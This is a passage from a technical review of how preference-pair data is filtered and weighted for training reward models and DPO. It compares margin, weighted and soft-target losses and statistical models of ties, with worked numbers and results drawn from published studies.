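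On the strongest pairs, training loss quickly fell to zero, and the reward model learned superficial patterns. The researchers countered this with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If labels are treated as 90% certain, for example, the loss is lowest when the chosen response scores 2.2 points higher than the rejected one, and a wider gap increases it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that, on HH-RLHF, reward models trained on the half of the pairs with the lowest training loss generalized better than those trained on pairs with high or unstable loss.

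Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose a simpler filter. They train one reward model on all the data and define a pair's Preference Difference as the absolute gap between the scores of its two responses. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4's preference matched the original label on fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

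The filtered reward models were about as accurate as those trained on all the data, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the human-chosen response, improved. If that rises while actual accuracy stays level, the model has become more confident but is not right more often. Stronger evidence comes from language models that Lin and colleagues trained against these reward models. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the human-chosen responses in the test data.

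| Language model | Reward model trained on all pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |

These figures come from the best of several subset sizes, which inflates the results for both filtered and random subsets, but the filtered subsets are still 6 to 9 points ahead. A larger gap between scores may help reinforcement learning even when it doesn't change which response scores higher.

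Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing than their experiments. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss averaged over many hypothetical labels, and argue that the mismatch shrinks as the gap Δ grows. For one pair, the squared mismatch is (1 − p)² × Δ². In their proof, they average the two factors separately, as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the gap. Without that step, the squared mismatch is 0.008 at Δ = 0.2 and 0.057 at Δ = 2. It is smaller for the near-tie because a model that scores two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 whichever one the annotator picks.

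Gooding and Mansoor provide the main evidence against keeping only clear pairs. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from Reddit summary comparisons that several annotators had judged. The sets contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the balanced spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate.

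Reward models also learned different things from the balanced set and the high-agreement set. When Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, training on the balanced set gave higher correlations for relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence (0.54 against 0.35). Training on the high-agreement set gave a higher correlation for factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35). This fits the idea that annotators' preferences can depend on different qualities in clear pairs than in close ones.

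The experiment is small and covers only summarization. The held-out pairs were a random sample, so their mix of easy and hard comparisons resembled the balanced set's, which may have given that set an advantage. Even so, a reward model in use must score whatever mix of responses the language model produces. As the language model improves, more of those comparisons may be close, and a reward model trained only on clear pairs would have had little training on such comparisons.

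### Filtering data for DPO

DPO has an additional difficulty with similar responses. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the chosen response − change in log-probability of the rejected response])

where both changes are relative to the starting model and β is a constant, often 0.1. Only the difference between the changes matters. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 25, the loss drops to 0.13, although the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Similar responses seem especially prone to it, because they share many words, and pushing down one can push down the other. For Llama 3, Meta added a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen text, partly to prevent this.

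Deng and colleagues give the clearest comparison between near-ties and contradicted labels for DPO. They used a strong reward model to score pairs from three data sets and trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs at a time. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model strongly agrees with the label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
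| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees with the label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on near-ties gave worse results than training on random pairs in all three data sets, but training on pairs with contradicted labels was much worse. Filtering by the absolute gap, as Lin and colleagues do, removes near-ties but keeps strongly contradicted pairs. On the Anthropic dialogues, filtering by the reward model's gap was no better than random selection, and training on all the pairs was better than either. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reward model was unfamiliar with the preferences in that data.

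Their own method therefore combines two estimates of the gap. One comes from the reward model, and the other from a small language model that they train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The second estimate measures how much that training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They convert each estimate into a probability that the label is right, then combine the two as if they were independent. Two probabilities of 0.8 give 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.3 give only 0.63, so a pair needs support from both estimates to rank highly.

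Models trained on 6,000 pairs selected with this method, or 10% of UltraFeedback, did better than models trained on the full data set. For two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on two variants of the data, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 4 points higher. After correction for length, the gain was between 1.4 and 4.1 points. Lin and colleagues also found a benefit for DPO. Llama 2 7B won 73.6% of comparisons when trained on the 60% of pairs with the largest gaps, compared with 66.8% when trained on all pairs.

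Some filters don't need quality scores. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) keep pairs for which the starting model gives the two responses very different probabilities per word fragment, whichever response it favors. In UltraFeedback, those pairs also had larger differences in quality ratings. Because this filter doesn't use the label, a developer could apply it before paying annotators. Models trained on 30–50% of the pairs gained up to 0.4 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, but Mistral 7B gained only 0.01 with 48% of the pairs and did best with 70%.

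Researchers still dispute whether DPO should discard hard pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that performance on two tests of instruction following fell sharply when training kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest reward differences, the same share that worked well for Deng and colleagues. The choice of tests may explain some of the conflict, since following instructions can depend on one small requirement, while AlpacaEval 2 rewards general quality. Different data and scoring methods could also explain it.

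Studies also define "hard" pairs differently. Deng and colleagues tested the claim that similar responses are more useful by selecting pairs with nearly equal scores on an automatic measure of how closely a response's text relates to its prompt. These pairs beat random ones in three of four comparisons after correction for length, and in one they also beat the full data set, by 35.0% to 32.3%. Responses with similar scores on this measure can differ clearly in quality, so near-ties in quality could still be poor training data.

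Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest using the closest pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. They first confirmed that DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs worked less well as the difference in ratings shrank. They then used DPO for the clearer pairs, from widest gap to narrowest, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 closest pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one, which avoids likelihood displacement.

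For Llama 3 8B, this method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. The score was lower when training stopped before the fine-tuning on the closest pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, the method scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. The AlpacaEval gain also disappeared when Pang and colleagues treated more pairs as close. With about half the data in that group, the win rate was 3.8%, roughly where the model had started.

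The experiment shows that the text in close pairs can be useful, but not that the preference labels are. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the rejected one might work just as well. Fine-tuning a second model on the rejected responses from the same pairs would test this. If that model did equally well, developers could train on such responses without paying anyone to compare them.

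## Training a reward model on preference strength

A developer can keep weakly preferred pairs and train on the annotators' grades as well as their choices. The standard loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ during training is the reward model's current score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. This loss treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" alike, although the second grade suggests that the scores should be further apart.

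### Adding a margin

The margin loss subtracts a number m, which is larger for stronger grades:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Subtracting a margin m from the difference in rewards multiplies the rejected response's strength by e^m in the Bradley–Terry formula. A margin of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7 and a margin of 3 by about 20, so the chosen response has to score well above the rejected one before the loss becomes small.

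The slope of the loss shows how hard each label pushes the two scores apart:

push = σ(m − Δ)

| Current gap Δ | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The margin makes little difference on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, because the gradient with respect to the score gap is already close to its maximum size of 1. It matters most on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With a margin of 3, a pair whose preferred response scores 3 points higher gets as large a gradient as a pair with equal scores gets without a margin.

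The learned scores therefore spread out. If 88% of annotators choose A, the plain loss is lowest at a score gap of 2. If every vote carried a margin of 3, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 4.9. For a 60% preference, the same margin widens the gap from 0.4 to 2.3, which corresponds to a 91% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. After training with margins, σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a response.

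### Llama 2's margin experiment

Meta introduced this loss for Llama 2 in 2023. Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. From the strongest grade to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows reward model accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
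|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Most of the gain was on pairs with a clear winner. The researchers concluded that large margins helped on those pairs but hurt on pairs of similar responses.

Meta gave no error bars, but the size of the test set allows a rough check. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, for a total of at most about 14,000. On that many pairs, the average gain of 0.5 percentage points from small margins amounts to 70 more correct rankings. Suppose the models with and without margins ranked 10% of the pairs, or 1,400, differently. Exactly one model would be right on each of those, so if the two were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 37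 correct rankings (the square root of 1,400). A difference of at least 70 in either direction would arise about 6% of the time.

The gain on "significantly better" pairs is much stronger evidence than the drop on the closest pairs. If a fifth of the test pairs were graded "significantly better", the 1.6-point gain from large margins would be about 45 pairs, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of 17. If a quarter of the pairs were in the closest group, the drop from 54.5% to 54.3% would be seven pairs. These estimates leave out the randomness of training, since a second run with the same loss function would give slightly different results.

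As a side effect, margins began to split the test-set scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. If most responses score near one of two extremes, the reward barely reflects small improvements within either cluster, which are the improvements that remain once a model's responses are mostly good.

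### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew, but it gives no figures.

With enough data, a reward model can learn preference strength from annotators' choices alone. If 90% of annotators prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and 60% prefer a table to a list, training without strength grades already produces a wider reward gap for the first pair than for the second. Grades help most when the training data has too few similar pairs to estimate those percentages.

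Meta had also stopped training on pairs with the two weakest grades, so the margin had fewer grades to distinguish. With Llama 2's large margins, the remaining pairs would all have had a margin of 2 or 3.

### Weighting pairs by strength

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the grade instead of subtracting the grade from the gap:

loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The effect is the same as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

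Weighting concentrates training on serious mistakes, while a margin keeps widening gaps that are already in the right direction. When the model ranks a "much better" pair wrongly by 3 points, the gradient of the weighted loss has a magnitude of 2.86, compared with 1.00 for a margin of 3. Once the model ranks the pair correctly by 3 points, the magnitude falls to 0.14 with weighting but is still 0.50 with the margin.

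Wang and colleagues argue that a margin can produce a high loss on a correct prediction and so might push the model away from it. When the preferred response scores 1 point higher and the margin is 3, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. But training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its value. The slopes are nearly equal in size, at 0.88 and 0.81, and both losses train the model to widen the gap in the correct direction. A better argument for weighting is that it doesn't require any particular distance between the scores.

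The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with each of the three losses. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. They repeated the comparison starting from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, and also trained language models with DPO versions of the three losses.

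| Loss | RewardBench, from Llama | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 |

The weighted loss came first in both reward model comparisons. From the Llama starting point, its advantage over the plain loss was largest on Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model can distinguish great responses from good ones. The weighted loss scored 83.5 there, the plain loss 80.3, and the margin loss 78.5. But the plain loss did best on reasoning tasks, scoring 97.9 against 96.0 for the weighted loss.

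For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated several saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Selecting models by their test scores inflates all the results and makes small differences between them less reliable. After DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, which are too large to distinguish the losses. The experiment moderately supports weighting over margins in a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs, but it does not show that the language model also benefits.

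The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before it was trained on any comparisons. Ratings of single responses were therefore about as useful as comparisons with weighted grades, and using both gave the best result.

### Soft targets

Margins and weights still treat every label as certain. A soft target instead gives training a probability to match. If z is the target probability that people prefer A, and Δ is now A's score minus B's, the loss is

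loss = −z × log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × log σ(−Δ)

The cross-entropy loss with a soft target z is lowest when σ(Δ) = z, where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1, and a target of 0.5 to a gap of zero. Training changes the gap in proportion to z − σ(Δ), which is negative when the gap is too wide, so the gap narrows. Margin and weighted losses never narrow the gap if all the votes favor the same response.

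The simplest soft target is the vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer A. If three of five prefer A, then z = 0.6. Training on the five votes separately with the plain loss has the same minimum, so vote shares are an improvement only over the common practice of reducing the votes to a majority label.

When each pair has only one label, the training target has to come from that label's grade. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain when this works. They assign each possible answer a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if response A is "better", 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0 for "worse". They assume only that the average value over all annotators equals the share of people who prefer A.

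Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With two answers, labels of 1 and 0 average 0.8 and have a standard deviation of 0.40. If "same" (0.5) is added, 60% of annotators could answer "better" (1) and 40% "same", which also averages 0.8 but has a standard deviation of 0.24. With all five answers, 20% could say "better" and 80% "slightly better" (0.75), which has the same average and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each label is then less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise. In their experiments, finer labels also made reward models more accurate, both on data like the training set and on different data.

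Real grades may not meet the assumption. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better, with a soft target of 0.75, and 40% find B slightly better, with a target of 0.25. The average target is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, not 0.60. The soft targets allow for uncertainty in each label, but the split in votes already reflects that uncertainty, so the learned reward gap is too small. The assumption also fails when a difference is small but obvious. If one response has a wrong date, for example, almost everyone would choose the other, even if they call it only "slightly better".

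Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a numerical meaning, but annotators must then predict other people's opinions as well as give their own. The researchers cite a 1907 report on a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Averaging cancels out individual errors like these, but it would not remove errors that most annotators share, such as overestimating how many people like long answers.

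### Soft targets from rating gaps

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate the target from the difference between the two responses' quality ratings:

z = σ(γ × rating difference)

The constant γ controls how quickly the target approaches 1 as the rating difference grows, and the researchers chose it by accuracy on validation data. In their example, a difference of 9 on a ten-point scale gives a target of 0.95, and a difference of 3 gives 0.7. The loss is lowest when the score gap equals γ times the rating difference, so the method sets a specific gap rather than a minimum one, despite its name.

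Kim and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses. Soft targets raised the average RewardBench score from 63.6 to 65.7 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved from 64.7 to 70.0 on Chat-Hard but fell from 70.2 to 64.1 on reasoning. As in Wang and colleagues' comparison, using preference strength helped with subtle differences between chat responses but lowered scores on reasoning.

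The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses. With 16 samples, the plain reward models did slightly better on MT-Bench. With 256, the soft-target models did better, by 0.12 points for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger. The more responses a reward model scores, the more likely it is to greatly overrate one of them, so this pattern would fit soft targets making extreme errors rarer. But the differences are tiny on a ten-point scale.

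Soft targets made a bigger difference for DPO on human data. Kim and colleagues used 55,000 examples from SHP, a data set of Reddit answers rated by net upvotes. Ordinary DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while soft targets raised it to 7.23. Removing pairs with small differences also helped, but raised the score to 7.08 at most. Upvotes combine many people's opinions, so one annotator's grade may not work as well.

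Label smoothing softens every target by the same amount. On UltraFeedback, it scored 7.12, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for soft targets. This suggests that soft targets helped because each one was matched to its pair, not because softer targets help in general.

When no ratings exist, Kim and colleagues propose estimating the difference in quality between two responses from how similar their texts are. This would be risky for close pairs. Two long answers whose merits balance out may share few words, and one of two nearly identical answers may contain a serious error.

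### Learning a distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, published in February 2026, replaces the single score with a distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls this an ordinal probabilistic reward model, or OPRM. A language model reads a request to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the method takes the probability it gives to each digit. The chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that a grade drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's:

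P(chosen wins) = sum over grades s of P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s)

Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a grade of 6 or 7, and the rejected one 5 or 6. A 7 is always higher than the rejected response's grade, and a 6 is higher half the time, so the chosen response has a 0.75 chance of getting the higher grade and a 0.25 chance of a tie. The loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. When scoring a response, the model uses the average grade, which is 6.5 for the chosen response and 5.5 for the rejected one. Using only the most likely grade produced so many ties that performance fell by 8.7–17.5%.

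The basic version still learns from choices alone. To add information about strength, the researchers label each response "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to put most of its probability on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. They tested both versions on role-play dialogues, using 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. Each score below is the average of four measures, including how often the model ranks a pair correctly and how often its top choice is a good response.

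| Training method | Role-play data only | With general preference data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Loss weighted by the difference in quality labels | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The paper calls the second method a margin loss, but its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, so the table has no results for Llama 2's margin. The weighted loss and basic OPRM scored almost the same. OPRM with quality labels did better than the weighted loss, which used the same labels more crudely. But on general benchmarks, the labels slightly lowered the overall score for three of the four model sizes. The researchers blame errors in those labels, which came mostly from GPT-4o, whereas human experts had labeled the role-play data.

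The paper also argues that a distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement between annotators, but the votes don't determine the distribution's shape. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and B always gets a score of 5. The loss is equally low if A gets a 6 with probability 60% and a 4 otherwise, or a 9 with probability 60% and a 1 otherwise. Training could produce either distribution whether annotators firmly disagree with each other or are all unsure, so two peaks don't show which is the case.

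### One divided vote under each loss

Suppose three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B. The table shows the gap at which each loss is lowest, with a positive gap favoring A. Margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The graded soft targets use Liu and colleagues' values, with a "much better" vote for B counting as 0.

| Loss | All five say "slightly better" | The two who prefer B say "much better" |
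|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Weighted | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Soft target from the vote share | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Soft target from the average grade | 0.20 | −0.20 |

In the first column, the plain loss is minimized where σ(Δ) = 3/5, so Δ = log(3/2) ≈ 0.41. The margin loss is minimized where 3σ(1 − Δ) = 2σ(1 + Δ), so Δ ≈ 0.73. The margin loss therefore turns a 60% preference into an apparent 68%, while the graded soft target reduces it to 55%.

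If the developer reduced the five votes to a majority label for A, the plain and margin losses would have no minimum. Training with either loss would keep widening the reward gap between A and B, even though two of the five annotators preferred B.

In the second column, two of the losses switch the winner from A to B. The weighted loss counts three votes for A and six for B, so its minimum is at log(3/6) = −0.69. The margin loss still favors A, because a margin can't raise the size of one vote's gradient above 1.

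A should score higher if the score is meant to predict what most people would choose, but B may deserve the higher score if it is meant to reflect how much the choice matters to people. For instance, two annotators may have spotted a dangerous error in A that the others missed. Under Nvidia's guidelines, annotators mark a correct answer as "much better" than an incorrect one, so weighting by strength also gives correctness more influence than style.

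### When annotators use the grades differently

All methods that use grades assume that "much better" means roughly the same thing from every annotator. But one annotator may call every clear difference "much better", while another reserves the grade for cases where the other response makes a dangerous mistake. A reward model trained with a fixed margin would then learn the annotators' grading habits as well as differences between the responses.

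The grades are informative on average. In Llama 2's experiment, the reward model trained without a margin, and so without the grades, was right on 79.1% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5% of the closest ones. However, an average over thousands of pairs can hide large differences between annotators.

Those differences do the most harm when annotators work on different subjects. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the better response in both coding and poetry pairs, but the coding annotators always say "much better" and the poetry annotators "slightly better". With margins of 3 and 1, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is 4.1 for coding and 2.2 for poetry. Reinforcement learning would then give nearly twice as much reward for an improvement in coding as for an equally preferred one in poetry. Weighting the loss by 3 and 1 instead leaves both gaps at 1.4, but if the reward model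 can't fit both subjects well, coding gets three times the influence.

Averaging several annotators' grades reduces the effect of any one person's habits. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs they had removed for widely split grades, the weighted model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the grades instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. These drops suggest that inconsistent labels do harm, although in the extra labels annotators also disagreed about which response was better.

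When each pair gets one label, a developer can assign pairs to annotators at random and compare how often each annotator uses each grade. If one annotator says "much better" on 40% of pairs and another on 10%, the developer can rescale their grades so that both have the same average strength. The developer can also have a second person judge some of the pairs to check whether the grades are equally reliable. If the second person prefers the same response in 85% of the pairs that one annotator graded "much better" but only 60% of those that another did, the two annotators' "much better" labels shouldn't get the same weight.

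A developer can test whether the reward model is learning from the pairs or from the annotators' habits by comparing three training runs. One uses the real grades, another shuffles them at random among the pairs, and the third replaces each grade with that annotator's average. If the shuffled grades work as well as the real ones, the grades aren't helping. If the real grades beat the shuffled ones but not the averages, the gain comes from who judged each pair, not from how much better they found the preferred response.

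## Training a reward model on ties

Margins and weights apply only when the annotator picks a winner. If annotators can also mark a tie, the developer can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for both responses, or train a model that predicts ties as a third outcome.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B. Four prefer A, one prefers B and five call a tie. Dropping the ties leaves A with 80% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry model. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 6.5 wins out of ten, or a gap of 0.62.

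Developers usually drop ties before DPO, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Rankings of finished models more often count a tie as half a win for each model, as Ameli and colleagues describe for Chatbot Arena. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this rule a heuristic and recommends modeling ties explicitly instead. However, Tang and colleagues' rating systems predicted Arena votes better when they ignored ties.

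In reward model training, counting a tie as half a win for each response is the same as using the soft target of 0.5 from the previous section. On average, this has the same effect as forcing a choice and having undecided annotators guess evenly. A developer who adds a tie button and then splits the ties therefore removes the noise from guessing but doesn't change the expected gap.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

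Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. They assumed, as in the earlier comparison of answer scales, that a judge perceives the quality gap with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α in either direction:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

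For decisive votes, this gives the same loss as Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of α on every pair. But ties pull the scores back together, so if the model is right, the margin doesn't make the gaps between scores larger than they really are.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from two requirements instead of a picture of perception. The odds of A winning rather than B must depend only on their strengths, as they do without ties. The chance of a tie must also be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. Together these give

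P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

where ν controls how common ties are. For two equal responses, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out. With ν = 1, all three terms in the denominator are 1 when Δ = 0, so the chance of a tie is 33%. At Δ = 2 the terms are 2.72, 0.37 and 1, and the chance of a tie is 1/4.09, or 24%.

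The table compares this with a Rao–Kupper model whose threshold, α = 0.69, also produces 33% ties between equal responses.

| Gap Δ | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 31% | 27% |
| 2 | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 3% |

The effect of dropping ties also depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, decisive votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a developer who drops the ties loses data but still gets the right gap on average. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the weaker response has to overcome both the gap and the threshold, so it wins fewer of the decisive votes than Bradley–Terry predicts. At a true gap of 2, A wins 79% of the time and B 6%, and dropping the ties would inflate the estimated gap to 2.5.

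Counting a tie as half a win for each response makes the estimated reward gap between them too small, whether votes follow Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's. For a true gap of 2, the estimate is 1.3 under Davidson's model and 1.8 under Rao and Kupper's.

### How a tie pulls two scores together

The training loss for a tie is −log P(tie), which is lowest when the two scores are equal. If A currently scores higher, a recorded tie lowers A's score and raises B's. The size of the pull has a simple form under each treatment:

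half-win or Davidson: pull = [P(A wins) − P(B wins)] / 2

Rao–Kupper: pull = P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Each treatment uses its own predicted probabilities.

| Gap Δ | Half-win | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper, α = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

A tie pulls the two scores together most strongly under the Rao–Kupper model, because that model makes ties very unlikely at wide gaps, so a tie there is strong evidence that the current gap is wrong. This is a disadvantage if some annotators call ties without reading the responses, since each careless tie on a pair with a clear winner pulls the scores together about twice as hard as it would under Davidson's model.

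Firth and colleagues note that fitting Davidson's model means matching its predictions to the data on each item's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties. In a tournament where every item meets every other equally often, the model therefore ranks the items in the same order as half-win points would, but the gaps between scores can differ. For the ten votes above, Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives a gap of 0.93, wider than the half-win rule's 0.62 because the model assigns a high probability to ties even when one response is better. The Rao–Kupper model with α = 0.69 gives 0.60.

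### Ties that become more common at a higher level

In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between the two scores and the tie parameter. With ν = 1, Davidson's model predicts 24% ties whether the two responses are scored 9 and 7 or −7 and −9. Neither model can represent annotators who call more ties between two excellent responses than between two poor ones with the same gap.

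Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, analyzed 19,453 international tournament chess games between players rated within 200 points of each other. After he controlled for the rating difference, draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose, especially among the highest-rated players. He suggests that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralizing each other's plans.

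Glickman's model lets the tie parameter depend on that average. Leaving out his terms for the advantage of playing white, each outcome's probability is proportional to

A wins: e^(r_A)

B wins: e^(r_B)

tie: e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁) × average score)

Dividing all three by e^(average score) turns this into Davidson's formula with

ν = e^(β₀ + β₁ × average score)

If β₁ is zero, the level of the scores doesn't affect how common ties are. If it is positive, ties become more common as both scores rise. In either case, the odds of A winning rather than B depend only on the gap between their scores.

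Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open between 2006 and 2019. He estimated β₀ at −0.471 and β₁ at 0.120, with a 95% interval for β₁ from 0.103 to 0.138. With these estimates, two equal players with a score of 0, which corresponds to a rating of 1500, would draw 24% of their games if neither had the advantage of playing white. For two players with a score of 2, a rating of about 1850, the formula gives 28%. The paper gives 49%, which doesn't follow from its formula. The effect on each game is modest, but the model fitted the data much better than one with a constant draw rate.

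The analogy with text is limited because a chess draw results from how the players respond to each other, while a tie between two responses is a reader's judgment. Strong chess players can cancel out each other's advantages, but a reader may still easily tell two excellent essays apart. Annotators who have no option to reject both responses may also mark poor pairs as ties, so β₁ could even be negative for text.

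Using Glickman's formula in a reward model also poses a technical problem. Chess players meet many opponents, so the results link all their scores on one scale. Reward model training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't determine the overall level of their scores. With a positive β₁ in Glickman's formula, that level affects the predicted share of ties. Training could then fit frequent ties on a prompt by raising both scores, even if annotators called ties because both answers were equally confusing. Separate quality ratings for some responses would help prevent this by showing whether pairs with many ties really are better.

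### Training on simulated ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, brought the Rao–Kupper model to reward learning. They asked what happens if annotators would really call ties but the developer forces them to choose. If annotators then guess evenly, an ordinary reward model learns

learned gap = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

where θ = e^α. The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small. At θ = 5, where annotators would call ties on 67% of equal pairs, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.3. But the formula never reverses the order of two responses. Ignoring ties therefore distorts how much better one response appears, and doesn't by itself reduce reward model accuracy.

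The first experiment used votes simulated from a known reward function. The model trained with ties estimated the reward gaps more accurately, and its advantage in average error grew from 0.021 at θ = 2 to 0.035 at θ = 10. The test favored this model because the simulated annotators followed the same formula as the model.

They next tried to correct the gap in data without ties. They trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

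| θ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

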